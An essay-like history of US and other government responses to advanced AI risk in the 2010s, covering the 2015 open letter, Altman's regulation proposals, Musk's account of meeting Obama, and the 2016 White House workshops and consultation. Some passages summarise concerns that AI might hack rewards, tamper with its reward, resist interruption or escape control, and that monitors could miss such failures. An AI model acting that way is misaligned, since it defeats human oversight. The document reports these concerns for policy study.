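# Government policy responses to advanced AI risk in the 2010s

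## The concern about advanced AI and what governments could do about it

In the 2010s a small group of researchers and technology founders warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day match or surpass people at most intellectual work, and that people might then lose control of it. Some of them asked governments to prepare. Officials in Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing began to write AI policy during the decade, but people still disagree about how far any of it addressed the warning. According to one account, governments did nothing, and private founders set up their own AI laboratories as a result.

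Much of the disagreement is about how far the AI that existed was from the AI that people feared. Narrow AI is a system for a particular task, such as translating text or playing Go. Every AI system in use in the early 2010s was narrow. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the US National Science and Technology Council, defines it in nearly the same words. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advanced AI risk means possible large-scale harm from general AI or superintelligence, including loss of human control. It does not include harm from present systems, such as a crash by a self-driving car. AI safety research is technical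 work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, whether or not the systems exist yet.

### The argument for concern

The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the central idea in 1965. If people built a machine that was better than they were at designing machines, it could design an even better one, which could then design a better one again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". If each round went quickly enough, people could soon face systems they no longer understood and whose decisions they could not reverse.

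Speed would do no harm if the system pursued the right goal, but goals are hard to specify. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, borrow an example from a standard textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor but specified a different goal. The owner can switch the robot off and try again, but the fear is that this would not be possible with a superintelligence.

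A sceptic can accept the vacuum cleaner example and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Improvements might come slowly, each harder to find than the last, which would give people time to notice and fix mistakes. Or general AI might be so remote that worrying about it now wastes effort. Russell and colleagues replied that researchers' estimates varied widely, but that few would claim with great confidence that the chance of success was negligible. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

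The insurance argument supports a small amount of spending. It gives much weaker support to a burdensome measure, such as a limit on research, because a government would want to know how likely the harm is, and there is no record of past losses from general AI on which to base an estimate. Predictions have also put advances in AI both too early and too late. Herbert Simon, one of the pioneers of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

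### From a sceptical panel to a bestseller

The field's scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question in 2008. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel's broad mandate from AAAI included considering the value of policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their experiments, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

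Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted research to define the explosion better, and members broadly agreed on the value of methods for verifying how complex systems behave. But the subgroup on these questions also recommended telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer problems. The chairs contrasted the biologists of 1975, who had needed to deal urgently with a fast-moving technique, with AI scientists, who openly called progress in their own field somewhat disappointing. The chairs made no request to any government.

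That July, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) brought the story to general readers, under a headline that expressed much more worry than the panel had. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that the meeting had changed his thinking, but the issue he now wanted to speak out about was the vast amount of data that companies and others collected on people's personal lives.

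In the ImageNet contest, programs had to identify what a set of photographs depicted. The best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people on the same measure. The National Science and Technology Council cited these figures as an example of progress that had surprised AI experts. It also noted that the achievement was brittle, since many such programs would confidently name an object in an image that looked to a person like random noise.

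Selman described how this had changed his colleagues' opinions in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a conference in January 2015. The AAAI panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers thought that progress was accelerating dramatically, chiefly because machine perception had started to work after more than half a century. Researchers had developed their reasoning and planning techniques on the assumption that somebody would supply the perceptual input. Even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, had driven around "blind", in Selman's words. The core ideas of neural networks, which learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, went back to the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had meanwhile moved on to other methods.

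Selman also made clear that computers still had trouble with common sense. For example, if a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", any reader knows that the table was made of Styrofoam. An official in 2015 could therefore see a machine beat people at labelling photographs and fail at a sentence that a child would follow. Expert forecasts did not settle how long governments had to prepare, either. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) cites a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2022 and 50 per cent by 2040.

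Several institutions had taken up the concern in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge to study threats to human survival, with AI as a main topic. In May 2014 Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.

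In July 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and, in Pueyo's judgement, the main reference for most people in the debate. Bostrom held that superintelligence would probably turn out either extremely well or extremely badly for humanity, and that much would depend on the goals its programmers gave it. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in January 2015 Bill Gates said that he agreed with Musk. These dates fit the common view that the book brought the subject to public attention, but Stephen Hawking, Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had already published a widely noticed warning in April 2014.

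Pueyo, an ecologist who argues for an economy without growth, complains that this literature treated superintelligence as a technical problem and left politics out. Readers who don't share his economics can still see the point. If the danger lies in badly specified goals, it is natural to turn to engineers and ask for research.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The field did ask for research. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no press and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. On the last morning, which was devoted to law, the question about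 legislation was how to protect "the AI industry and consumers". The main example was liability for accidents with self-driving cars.

Few of the participants profiled in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) worked in government. Most were academics, company researchers or people from non-profit organisations. One had worked on science policy at the White House before she joined Google, and another had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission before he returned to teaching law.

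The open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, and the number later passed 8,000. Horvitz and Selman signed, as did Hawking, Musk and the three founders of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought the year before. So did Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the press had dwelt too much on the risks. The letter had to be mild for all these people to sign it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended "expanded research" to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial". The words "government", "regulation" and "superintelligence" do not occur in the letter, and the signatories did not say who should fund the research. Musk gave the institute $10 million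 for such research the same month.

The longer document that went with the letter, by Russell and colleagues, divides the technical work into four problems:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them has no unwanted effects;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, which covers how people can still correct a system once it is running.

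The document treats policy as a subject for study. The three researchers asked which policies were worth examining and how to judge them, and they suggested criteria such as enforceability and the ability to reduce risk without stifling useful technology. They came closest to proposing government action in a passage on law, where they said governments would need to find a way to bring in expertise. They mentioned a panel of professionals and academics as one possibility and noted that the legal scholar Ryan Calo had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission.

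In a 2015 interview with *Science*, which Pueyo quotes, Russell gave a reason for calling for research but not regulation. Nuclear regulation deals with objects and materials, he said, while AI would be a bewildering variety of software that nobody could yet describe. He knew of no large movement for regulation, inside or outside the field, "because we don't know how to write such regulation". Selman had made a similar point in Puerto Rico. He thought AI researchers might agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but that the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder to restrict. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers did call for an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons, in another letter from the Future of Life Institute. They were willing to ask for a binding rule when they could specify what it should forbid. The field as a whole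 asked governments for nothing so definite on general AI, though some technology founders took their own requests to Washington that year.

### What a government could do

A government that took the warning seriously could convene conversations, monitor applications, support research, adapt regulation or create a standing body of the kind Calo proposed. The National Science and Technology Council included the first four in its list of federal roles. The five options can be ranked by how strong a commitment each represents.

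| Tool | What the government does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Officials follow progress and look for early warnings | Knowledge inside a department, perhaps a report |
| Convening experts | Officials hold workshops or hearings, or invite written comments | A public record of opinion |
| Funding research | An agency pays for work on the problem | Results and trained people, while the money lasts |
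| Standing body | A government creates an office or commission with a continuing duty | Staff who must keep returning to the problem |
| Binding rules | Legislators or regulators require or forbid something | A legal duty on those who build or use AI |

Strength here means how firmly a response commits a government, which is a poor guide to its results. A well-informed monitoring team might do more good than a commission with nothing to enforce.

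Most of the early activity took place in the United States, where two White House bodies handled measures at the lower end of the scale above. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress established in 1976, advises the president on science and technology in policy and the budget. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which OSTP's director manages, coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. A request for information, which is a US agency's formal public call for written comments, counts as convening on the scale.

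Inaction on advanced AI risk means that a government has no binding rule, standing body or dedicated budget aimed at that risk. A government that only publishes reports and holds workshops still counts as inactive, because it has spent only some staff time and can drop the subject the next day without consequence. The term does not by itself imply blame, since an official who believed that general AI was a century away could have defended not using any of the three stronger measures.

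Under the definition, a measure counts only if it is "aimed at that risk". Safety rules for drones and self-driving cars are binding rules about AI, but they don't count because they deal with narrow systems. Research is harder to classify. Russell and colleagues expected work on verifying ordinary software to help later with more general systems, so a grant for safer self-driving cars might also help with the more distant risk from advanced AI. The grant still doesn't count unless somebody set the money aside for that risk, so a government could fund useful work and still be classed as inactive.

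## Appeals to the US government in 2015

At least two technology founders wanted the US government to regulate advanced AI in 2015. Sam Altman, the president of the start-up investment company Y Combinator, argued for regulation in blog posts that year. Elon Musk argued for it in person to President Barack Obama, according to accounts Musk gave years later. By the end of 2015, Altman, Musk and several others had founded OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory.

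### Altman's proposal

In a February 2015 essay on technological revolutions, Altman called it "astonishing" that there were no serious efforts to combat threats from synthetic biology and AI. In *YC President Sam Altman*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, one reader welcomed the attention but complained that Altman had concentrated on mundane risks such as job losses.

In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his term for what others call superintelligence, was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book and argued that a system could wipe people out without hating them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He thought SMI was probably still some way off, but he did not trust anyone's estimate. If human intelligence came from a small number of algorithms and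 a lot of computing power, researchers might be completely off track, or they might be "one algorithm away".

Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, appeared in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). He called on the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of SMI. He generally thought governments regulated technology too much, but made an exception when human survival was at stake. He wrote that the work would need a new agency because the US had "broken all trust with the tech community". He wanted regulation to cover both deliberate misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control, and accidents in which a new system behaved unpredictably. He listed five things that regulation should do.

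| Aim | What Altman proposed | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Observe progress | Look around the world for groups that seem to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Have companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do, but not how they built them. | Monitoring, plus a binding rule if companies had to take part |
| Prevent accidents | Require safeguards past "a certain checkpoint". For example, allow development only on computers with no network connection, make a person approve each round of self-improvement, and have outsiders review parts of the code. | Binding rules |
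| Restrict the first SMI | Require that it cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity. It should detect other SMI under development but take no action, and otherwise have no effect on the world. | Binding rules |
| Pay for research | Give "lots of funding" to groups that comply, especially those doing safety research. | Funding research |
| Prepare for coexistence | Work out in the longer term how people can live safely with SMI, perhaps by merging with machines. | None specified |

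Altman's proposed agency would be a standing body, so his requests covered every policy tool on the scale except convening experts. The White House started by convening experts in 2016.

In 2015, officials could have acted on some of Altman's proposals at once, since asking companies for regular demonstrations and funding safety research required no scientific advance. The safeguards against accidents were harder to turn into law because Altman did not define the checkpoint at which they would begin. He doubted that they would prevent anything but accidental errors, since people would always be the weak link. He also acknowledged that nobody knew how to make the first superhuman machine intelligence obey the restrictions he proposed for it, and he wanted research on that to start immediately. Russell's remark that nobody knew how to write regulation for general AI is a good objection to those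 restrictions, but a much weaker one to the demonstrations.

Altman expected the rules to work largely by making it hard for developers who ignored them to find funding, since most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. This would do little to restrain a foreign government with its own programme, but Altman thought the first SMI would probably come from a well-funded group and involve US companies in some way. He also expected governments to be able to outspend any private company once they took SMI seriously.

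He disagreed with people who feared that regulation would drive the work abroad, arguing that US companies had such a large head start and so much talent that "a little bit of regulation" would not cost them the lead. This argument is persuasive for an occasional demonstration to a regulator, but less persuasive for a rule that a person must approve every round of self-improvement. Such a rule could slow a law-abiding company a great deal just when speed mattered most.

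Altman admitted that the proposal was not nearly specific enough and called it the beginning of a conversation. Those he thanked for reading drafts included Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company Anthropic. Altman published the proposal on his personal blog and did not address it to any particular official, so no one in the government was obliged to respond.

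### The regulation letter

Altman also planned a letter about regulation, according to emails between him and Musk that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", adding that the project would obviously comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. On 24 June he sent a fuller plan for a laboratory. The fifth point in that message concerns "the regulation letter" (Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

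Altman thought they should wait until the laboratory was under way before he released the letter. He would then explain that the project had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off the signatories, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied that night that he agreed with everything.

The email implies that the letter would have called for some kind of binding rules, but Altman did not quote from it or say who would receive it. The US government would have been a natural recipient, given his blog post three months earlier. His hope that others would join later suggests that few people had agreed to sign.

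The emails do not show that Altman ever sent the letter. The November and December 2015 emails cover the laboratory's legal structure, its recruits and their pay, and the wording of its announcement. Altman's 8 December draft of the opening paragraphs promises research for the benefit of humanity and does not mention regulation. If he never sent the letter, the government cannot have ignored it. At least in June, Altman himself chose to delay it so that the laboratory could come first.

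### Musk's meeting with Obama

Isaacson (2023) gives the fullest account of the meeting in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an article adapted from his biography of Musk. Musk had been holding dinners to discuss AI safety and ways to counter Google. He approached Obama, who agreed to see him alone in May 2015. Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but he realised that the subject would not "rise to the level of something that he would do anything about". Isaacson quotes nobody else on the conversation.

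Even the date of the meeting is uncertain. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (Mollman, 2023), a Fortune article published a few months before Isaacson's, mentions only that Obama had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015. Musk has said he had just one private meeting with Obama as president. The February dinner may therefore have been a separate occasion with other guests, or it may have been that meeting, in which case Isaacson has the wrong month. Neither article cites a White House visitor log or the president's schedule, either of which might settle the date.

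Musk described his meeting with Obama publicly well before he sued OpenAI. On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, he said that he had met Obama "just for one reason" and that Obama "certainly listened", according to Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors*. In the same interview, he said that "nobody listened" during his years of trying to get people to slow down and regulate AI, according to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018). The two remarks are compatible if he meant that Obama listened but did nothing. In April 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he had used the meeting "to encourage AI regulation" and not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, as Mollman reported.

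Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California. He told the jury that he had "spent an hour" warning Obama, according to Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI*. He said the warning had so little effect because AI at the time "was not good enough to seem scary smart" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). This differs slightly from what he told Isaacson, that Obama had understood the danger but had not given it priority.

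Musk's accounts differ in a more important way on what he asked for. In 2023 he said that he had encouraged regulation. In testimony quoted in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he said, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI." He may have done both in the same meeting and left the request out of his testimony. If he did ask for regulation, he was asking for the strongest policy tool on the scale. But if he only gave a warning, he asked for no policy tool, and the president did not turn down a request.

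OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, challenged the story in cross-examination by asking Musk whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Axios does not report an answer. Savitt was trying to show that Musk was an unreliable witness, and according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he repeatedly confronted Musk with inconsistencies between his testimony and his earlier deposition. Savitt's question is not evidence that the meeting was about something else. But the story is weak because everything known about the conversation comes from Musk, one of the two people in the room, who by 2026 had a financial interest in looking like a long-standing advocate of AI safety. The 2018 interview answers part of this objection, since it predates the lawsuit and Musk therefore cannot have invented the story for the case.

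The trial did little to clarify the matter. AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company’s evolution* (2026) reported that on 30 April the judge told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity. The case was about OpenAI's move away from non-profit status, so the jury did not need to decide what Musk had told Obama when it rejected his suit in May.

Obama came close to answering Savitt's question in a 2016 interview with WIRED, ten years before Savitt asked it. He said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about superintelligent machines, and that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that might show general AI approaching. The passage appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

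Obama's 2016 remark is the best corroboration available. He associated Musk with superintelligence and spoke of conversations rather than press reports, and there was no lawsuit at the time that his words could have affected. But "all of us" might include other officials or the people at the interview, and "folks like Elon Musk" does not necessarily refer to a private meeting with Musk. Obama gave no date and did not say that Musk or anyone else had asked him for regulation. The remark makes it likely that Musk raised the subject with him at some point, but it does not confirm that they spent a whole meeting on it or that Musk proposed a rule.

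BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015) shows that Musk was privately worried about AI. It describes a new biography in which the reporter Ashlee Vance recalled a dinner with him. Musk feared that Page, Google's chief executive, might be building a fleet of AI-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind, and told Vance, "I'm really worried about this." This fear makes it plausible that Musk spent an hour alone with the president talking about AI, but the article does not mention Obama.

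Musk's later requests to officials are much better documented than his appeal to Obama. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and called for government oversight (Morris, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, 2017). The next year, on Rogan's podcast, he suggested a government committee to study the issue (Indie Auto, *Elon Musk’s infamous interview*, 2018). No comparable record shows whether he asked Obama for a committee, a regulator, a law or just his attention.

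## The White House workshops and public consultation of 2016

The White House began consulting the public about AI on 3 May 2016, fourteen months after Altman called on governments to regulate it. Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced four public workshops, a new committee of federal agencies and a report due later that year (Robohub, *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, 2016). He attributed the timing to recent research breakthroughs and the investment they had attracted. Felten wrote that AI could help doctors diagnose disease and make roads safer, but that it would also phase out some jobs and that AI systems could "behave in surprising ways". He thought existing AI was nothing like "the general, adaptable intelligence that humans exhibit", and he did not mention superintelligence. Fortune (2016) gave displaced workers and autonomous weapons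 as its examples of possible harm.

### The workshops and the subcommittee

Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) listed four workshops with their dates and cities. The National Science and Technology Council later counted five. Stanford University co-hosted the extra one in Palo Alto on 23 June, during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. OSTP probably added it to the series afterwards, because a notice it published on 27 June still referred to four workshops.

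| Date | City | Co-hosts with OSTP | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | University of Washington, National Economic Council | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington | AAAI, Computing Community Consortium | AI for social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Stanford University | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University | Safety and control |
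| 7 July | New York | New York University, National Economic Council | Social and economic effects |

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Most of the programme had little to do with advanced AI. In Washington, researchers talked about tracking whales and turtles and planning patrols against poachers. The New York organisers limited their workshop to the next five to ten years.

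The new committee was the NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the Executive Office of the President. Felten co-chaired it with a scientist from the Department of Commerce. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the US chief technology officer, was its executive secretary and the contact for the written consultation that followed.

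Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that the federal system was "woefully unprepared" for AI, and presented the subcommittee as the White House's response. The subcommittee was the closest the process came to producing a standing body. Its members had a continuing duty to watch for technical milestones in government, in companies and abroad, which would have covered an advance towards general AI. But nobody assigned them the subject of advanced AI risk, and Felten wrote that until the end of the administration they would work on getting agencies to use more AI in public services. The subcommittee therefore counts as monitoring and does not end inaction in the sense defined earlier.

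### Two days at Carnegie Mellon

Of the workshops in the series, the one in Pittsburgh was the best suited to discussing loss of control. The organisers wrote in Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that many technical leaders now saw doubts about safety as the main limit on the use of AI. Their example was a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) reports that William Scherlis, the lead organiser, saw a "window of opportunity" to make safety part of ordinary AI engineering while the practice was still young.

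On 27 June, the first day of the event, Carnegie Mellon University held a technical workshop on its own, after inviting white papers. On 28 June it held the public workshop with OSTP, at which 17 experts spoke. The programme in its *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Eric Horvitz, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei on the technical day. These three addressed advanced AI most directly, and none of them was on the programme for the day OSTP co-sponsored. Felten spoke on both days, so the White House was also represented at the technical workshop.

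One attendee, who was interested in how people might control a superintelligent system, published selective notes on the talks. The attendee warned that the notes overstate how often superintelligence came up, since most speakers discussed how to verify the systems of the time. The programme confirms who spoke and when, but the arguments below are the attendee's paraphrases.

Horvitz, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel with Selman in 2009, first discussed ordinary errors. He suggested using several models of the same problem and looking into anything that appeared wrong in any of them, to catch failures nobody had thought to test for. He then brought up superintelligence, which amused the audience of perhaps 70 to 100 people. He called it the elephant in the room and the reason some people had come. He told scientists to engage with the public's worries and with the experts who shared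 them, but did not say whether he thought the worries were reasonable.

Mallah argued that the parameters a machine-learning system adjusts do not correspond neatly to the things people care about, so even a slight error in one of its values could lead to a very bad outcome. He said that a system exploring an open-ended world will also discover itself, and might then tamper with its own reward or escape control. He wanted researchers to extend their verification methods to systems that modify themselves. The audience listened quietly, and nobody asked him about these points in the panel discussion afterwards.

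Amodei, then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, took a position between Mallah and the sceptics. He thought the public paid too much attention to general AI and that it was too early to work on its dangers directly. But he saw those dangers as extreme versions of accidents that could already happen, such as a system exploiting a badly chosen objective, so he thought anyone worried about the distant future should start with present systems. His argument made it much easier for a sceptical agency to fund useful work, because the agency did not have to believe in superintelligence first. The attendee thought that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and his colleagues had just published, addressed largely the same problems as MIRI's research, in language that mainstream researchers found easier to accept.

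Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, who said he represented the consensus of its computer scientists, worried more about the public's reaction to AI than about the technology itself. He argued that AI could soon save many lives, but that a single accident might frighten people into overlooking this benefit and bring research to a halt. He put this danger only 12 to 24 months away. One developer's carelessness, he said, could cause another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, for the whole field. Andrew Grotto, who was responsible for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, compared AI with genetically modified crops. He said Europeans in the 1990s had focused on a few health incidents and ignored the crops' benefits. He advised his listeners never to assume that the public would recognize the benefits of a new technology.

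According to the attendee, most researchers and officials in Pittsburgh shared this fear. It gave them a strong reason to make self-driving cars and medical systems reliable, and a reason to avoid the subject of superintelligence, which could alarm people even without an accident.

The two officials who directed research said more about the technology. John Launchbury, who directed an office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), credited sustained government investment with progress in AI. When someone asked whether the United States should be slow and secure or fast and risky in an arms race, he said it should be fast and secure. Jason Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. He named four requirements for AI systems: verification, validation, security and control. He wanted benchmarks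 for progress in machine learning because he thought tracking it would matter for global security. He also invited anyone, with or without credentials, to send IARPA a research proposal.

No one supported regulation of the kind Altman had proposed. When one panel discussed the government's options, none of the panellists would say that the government should regulate how people design AI. They preferred that it work with developers and set standards for certification.

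The attendee was surprised that almost everyone refused to take long-term risk seriously. This was one person's impression after talking to about a dozen people outside the organisations concerned with existential risk, and the attendee may have been quick to notice dismissiveness. But the notes focus more on superintelligence, so they are more likely to exaggerate interest in it than understate it.

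### The request for information

The written consultation opened on 27 June, the first day of the Pittsburgh event, when OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. FedScoop's *White House seeks public input on artificial intelligence* quoted Felten as wanting to learn "how America can best prepare for the future of AI". Anyone could reply in up to 2,000 words by web form, fax or post until 22 July.

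OSTP's notice listed eleven topics, including law, jobs, research gaps and training data. The third was "safety and control issues". The notice did not distinguish between narrow and general AI, so the responses covered both runaway drones and human extinction.

Felten and Lyons (2016) published the 161 responses on 6 September, but that figure overstates how many people replied. In the collected responses, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one person appears three times in a row, a student appears twice with the same text, and X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company, has two nearly identical entries. The American College of Radiology sent several pages on patient consent and medical images, while another respondent wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A truck driver asked the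 government to heed the threat to his job. The totals don't measure expert or public opinion, because the respondents selected themselves. The submissions are more useful as a record of what particular people and organisations wanted.

### Requests for research and for rules

A reader of *Superintelligence* might have expected Bostrom to ask for regulation. Writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, he called it "extremely premature and undesirable", because AI was not nearly powerful enough to threaten society and might not be for decades. He asked the government to fund technical safety research, and he suggested that the new subcommittee consult groups that study the long-term risks. He described four research topics as "shovel ready":

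- scalable oversight, or getting a system to behave as if people supervised it closely when they can give it little or no feedback;
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist people who try to stop it;
- reward hacking, or preventing a system from taking its objective so literally that it causes problems in order to earn a reward for solving them;
- value learning, or working out what people want without direct feedback from them, even if they are not perfectly rational.

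Researchers could begin work on all four using the systems of 2016. In his submission, Mallah asked for at least 5 per cent of AI funding to go to safety, robustness, interpretability and the alignment of AI with human values.

MIRI selected passages on safety from the responses, including one by its executive director, Nate Soares, who recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" and in favour of technical research. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, a laboratory then about seven months old, wrote that public funding could help researchers work early on systems that learn what their users value, "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that private money might not be enough. AI research produced valuable products that paid for more research, but work on safety and the wider consequences could be underfunded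 because it lay outside most companies' focus.

Bostrom named two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared his long-term concerns, but DeepMind did not raise those concerns in its own submission. The company wrote about health care, bias and data security, and asked the government to support a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

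Several people asked for binding rules on AI in general. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted the law to require transparency about the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. To enforce this, he proposed research on detecting hidden systems by their use of electricity, chips and network capacity, similar to the monitoring Altman had suggested. Respondent 92 in OSTP's collection wanted licences and government oversight for the riskiest classes of computing system, and predicted that industry would fight the idea "tooth and nail". Boeing's Manuel Beltran thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Because no test can prove that a learning system will never do wrong, he suggested licensing AI the way states license human drivers.

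These requests for regulation were in the record, but the best-known researchers on advanced AI risk, including Bostrom and Soares, had advised against them.

### Submissions against alarm

AAAI told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. It said successes such as DeepMind's Go program had created a false impression that machines had general intelligence, and it opposed any curb on research based on "false perceptions of threat". Bostrom cited a survey in which most experts expected AI to be able to do most human jobs by 2050. The two claims are compatible, since a researcher can expect highly capable machines without expecting people to lose control of them.

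AAAI called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering. It also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up with them. The proposed limits came closer to a binding rule than anything Bostrom had requested.

AAAI and Soares disagreed about what kind of problem loss of control is. AAAI saw it as no different from loss of control of any other autonomous system, and proposed using AI to detect abnormal behaviour and shut the system down. Soares was concerned with failures like the robot vacuum cleaner's, in which a system pursues its programmed goals "all too well". A monitor that looks for malfunctions could easily miss such a failure, because the system would be doing what its programmers had told it to do. AAAI's method is still useful for the many failures that look abnormal.

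Sven Koenig, in a submission for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. He warned against exaggerated optimism as well as pessimism. People who overestimate AI may use it carelessly, he wrote, and their disappointment could cause a backlash against research. The attendee had noticed a similar fear in Pittsburgh.

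Tim Day wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. A few members of the public had written about self-aware robots and *The Terminator*, but Soares expressly rejected that story, and none of Bostrom's four topics requires a machine to be conscious. The Chamber's separate case against regulation was that existing laws and specialist agencies already covered privacy, security and safety, and that broad rules would be a mistake for such a young technology. It supported government help for basic research on safety and bias.

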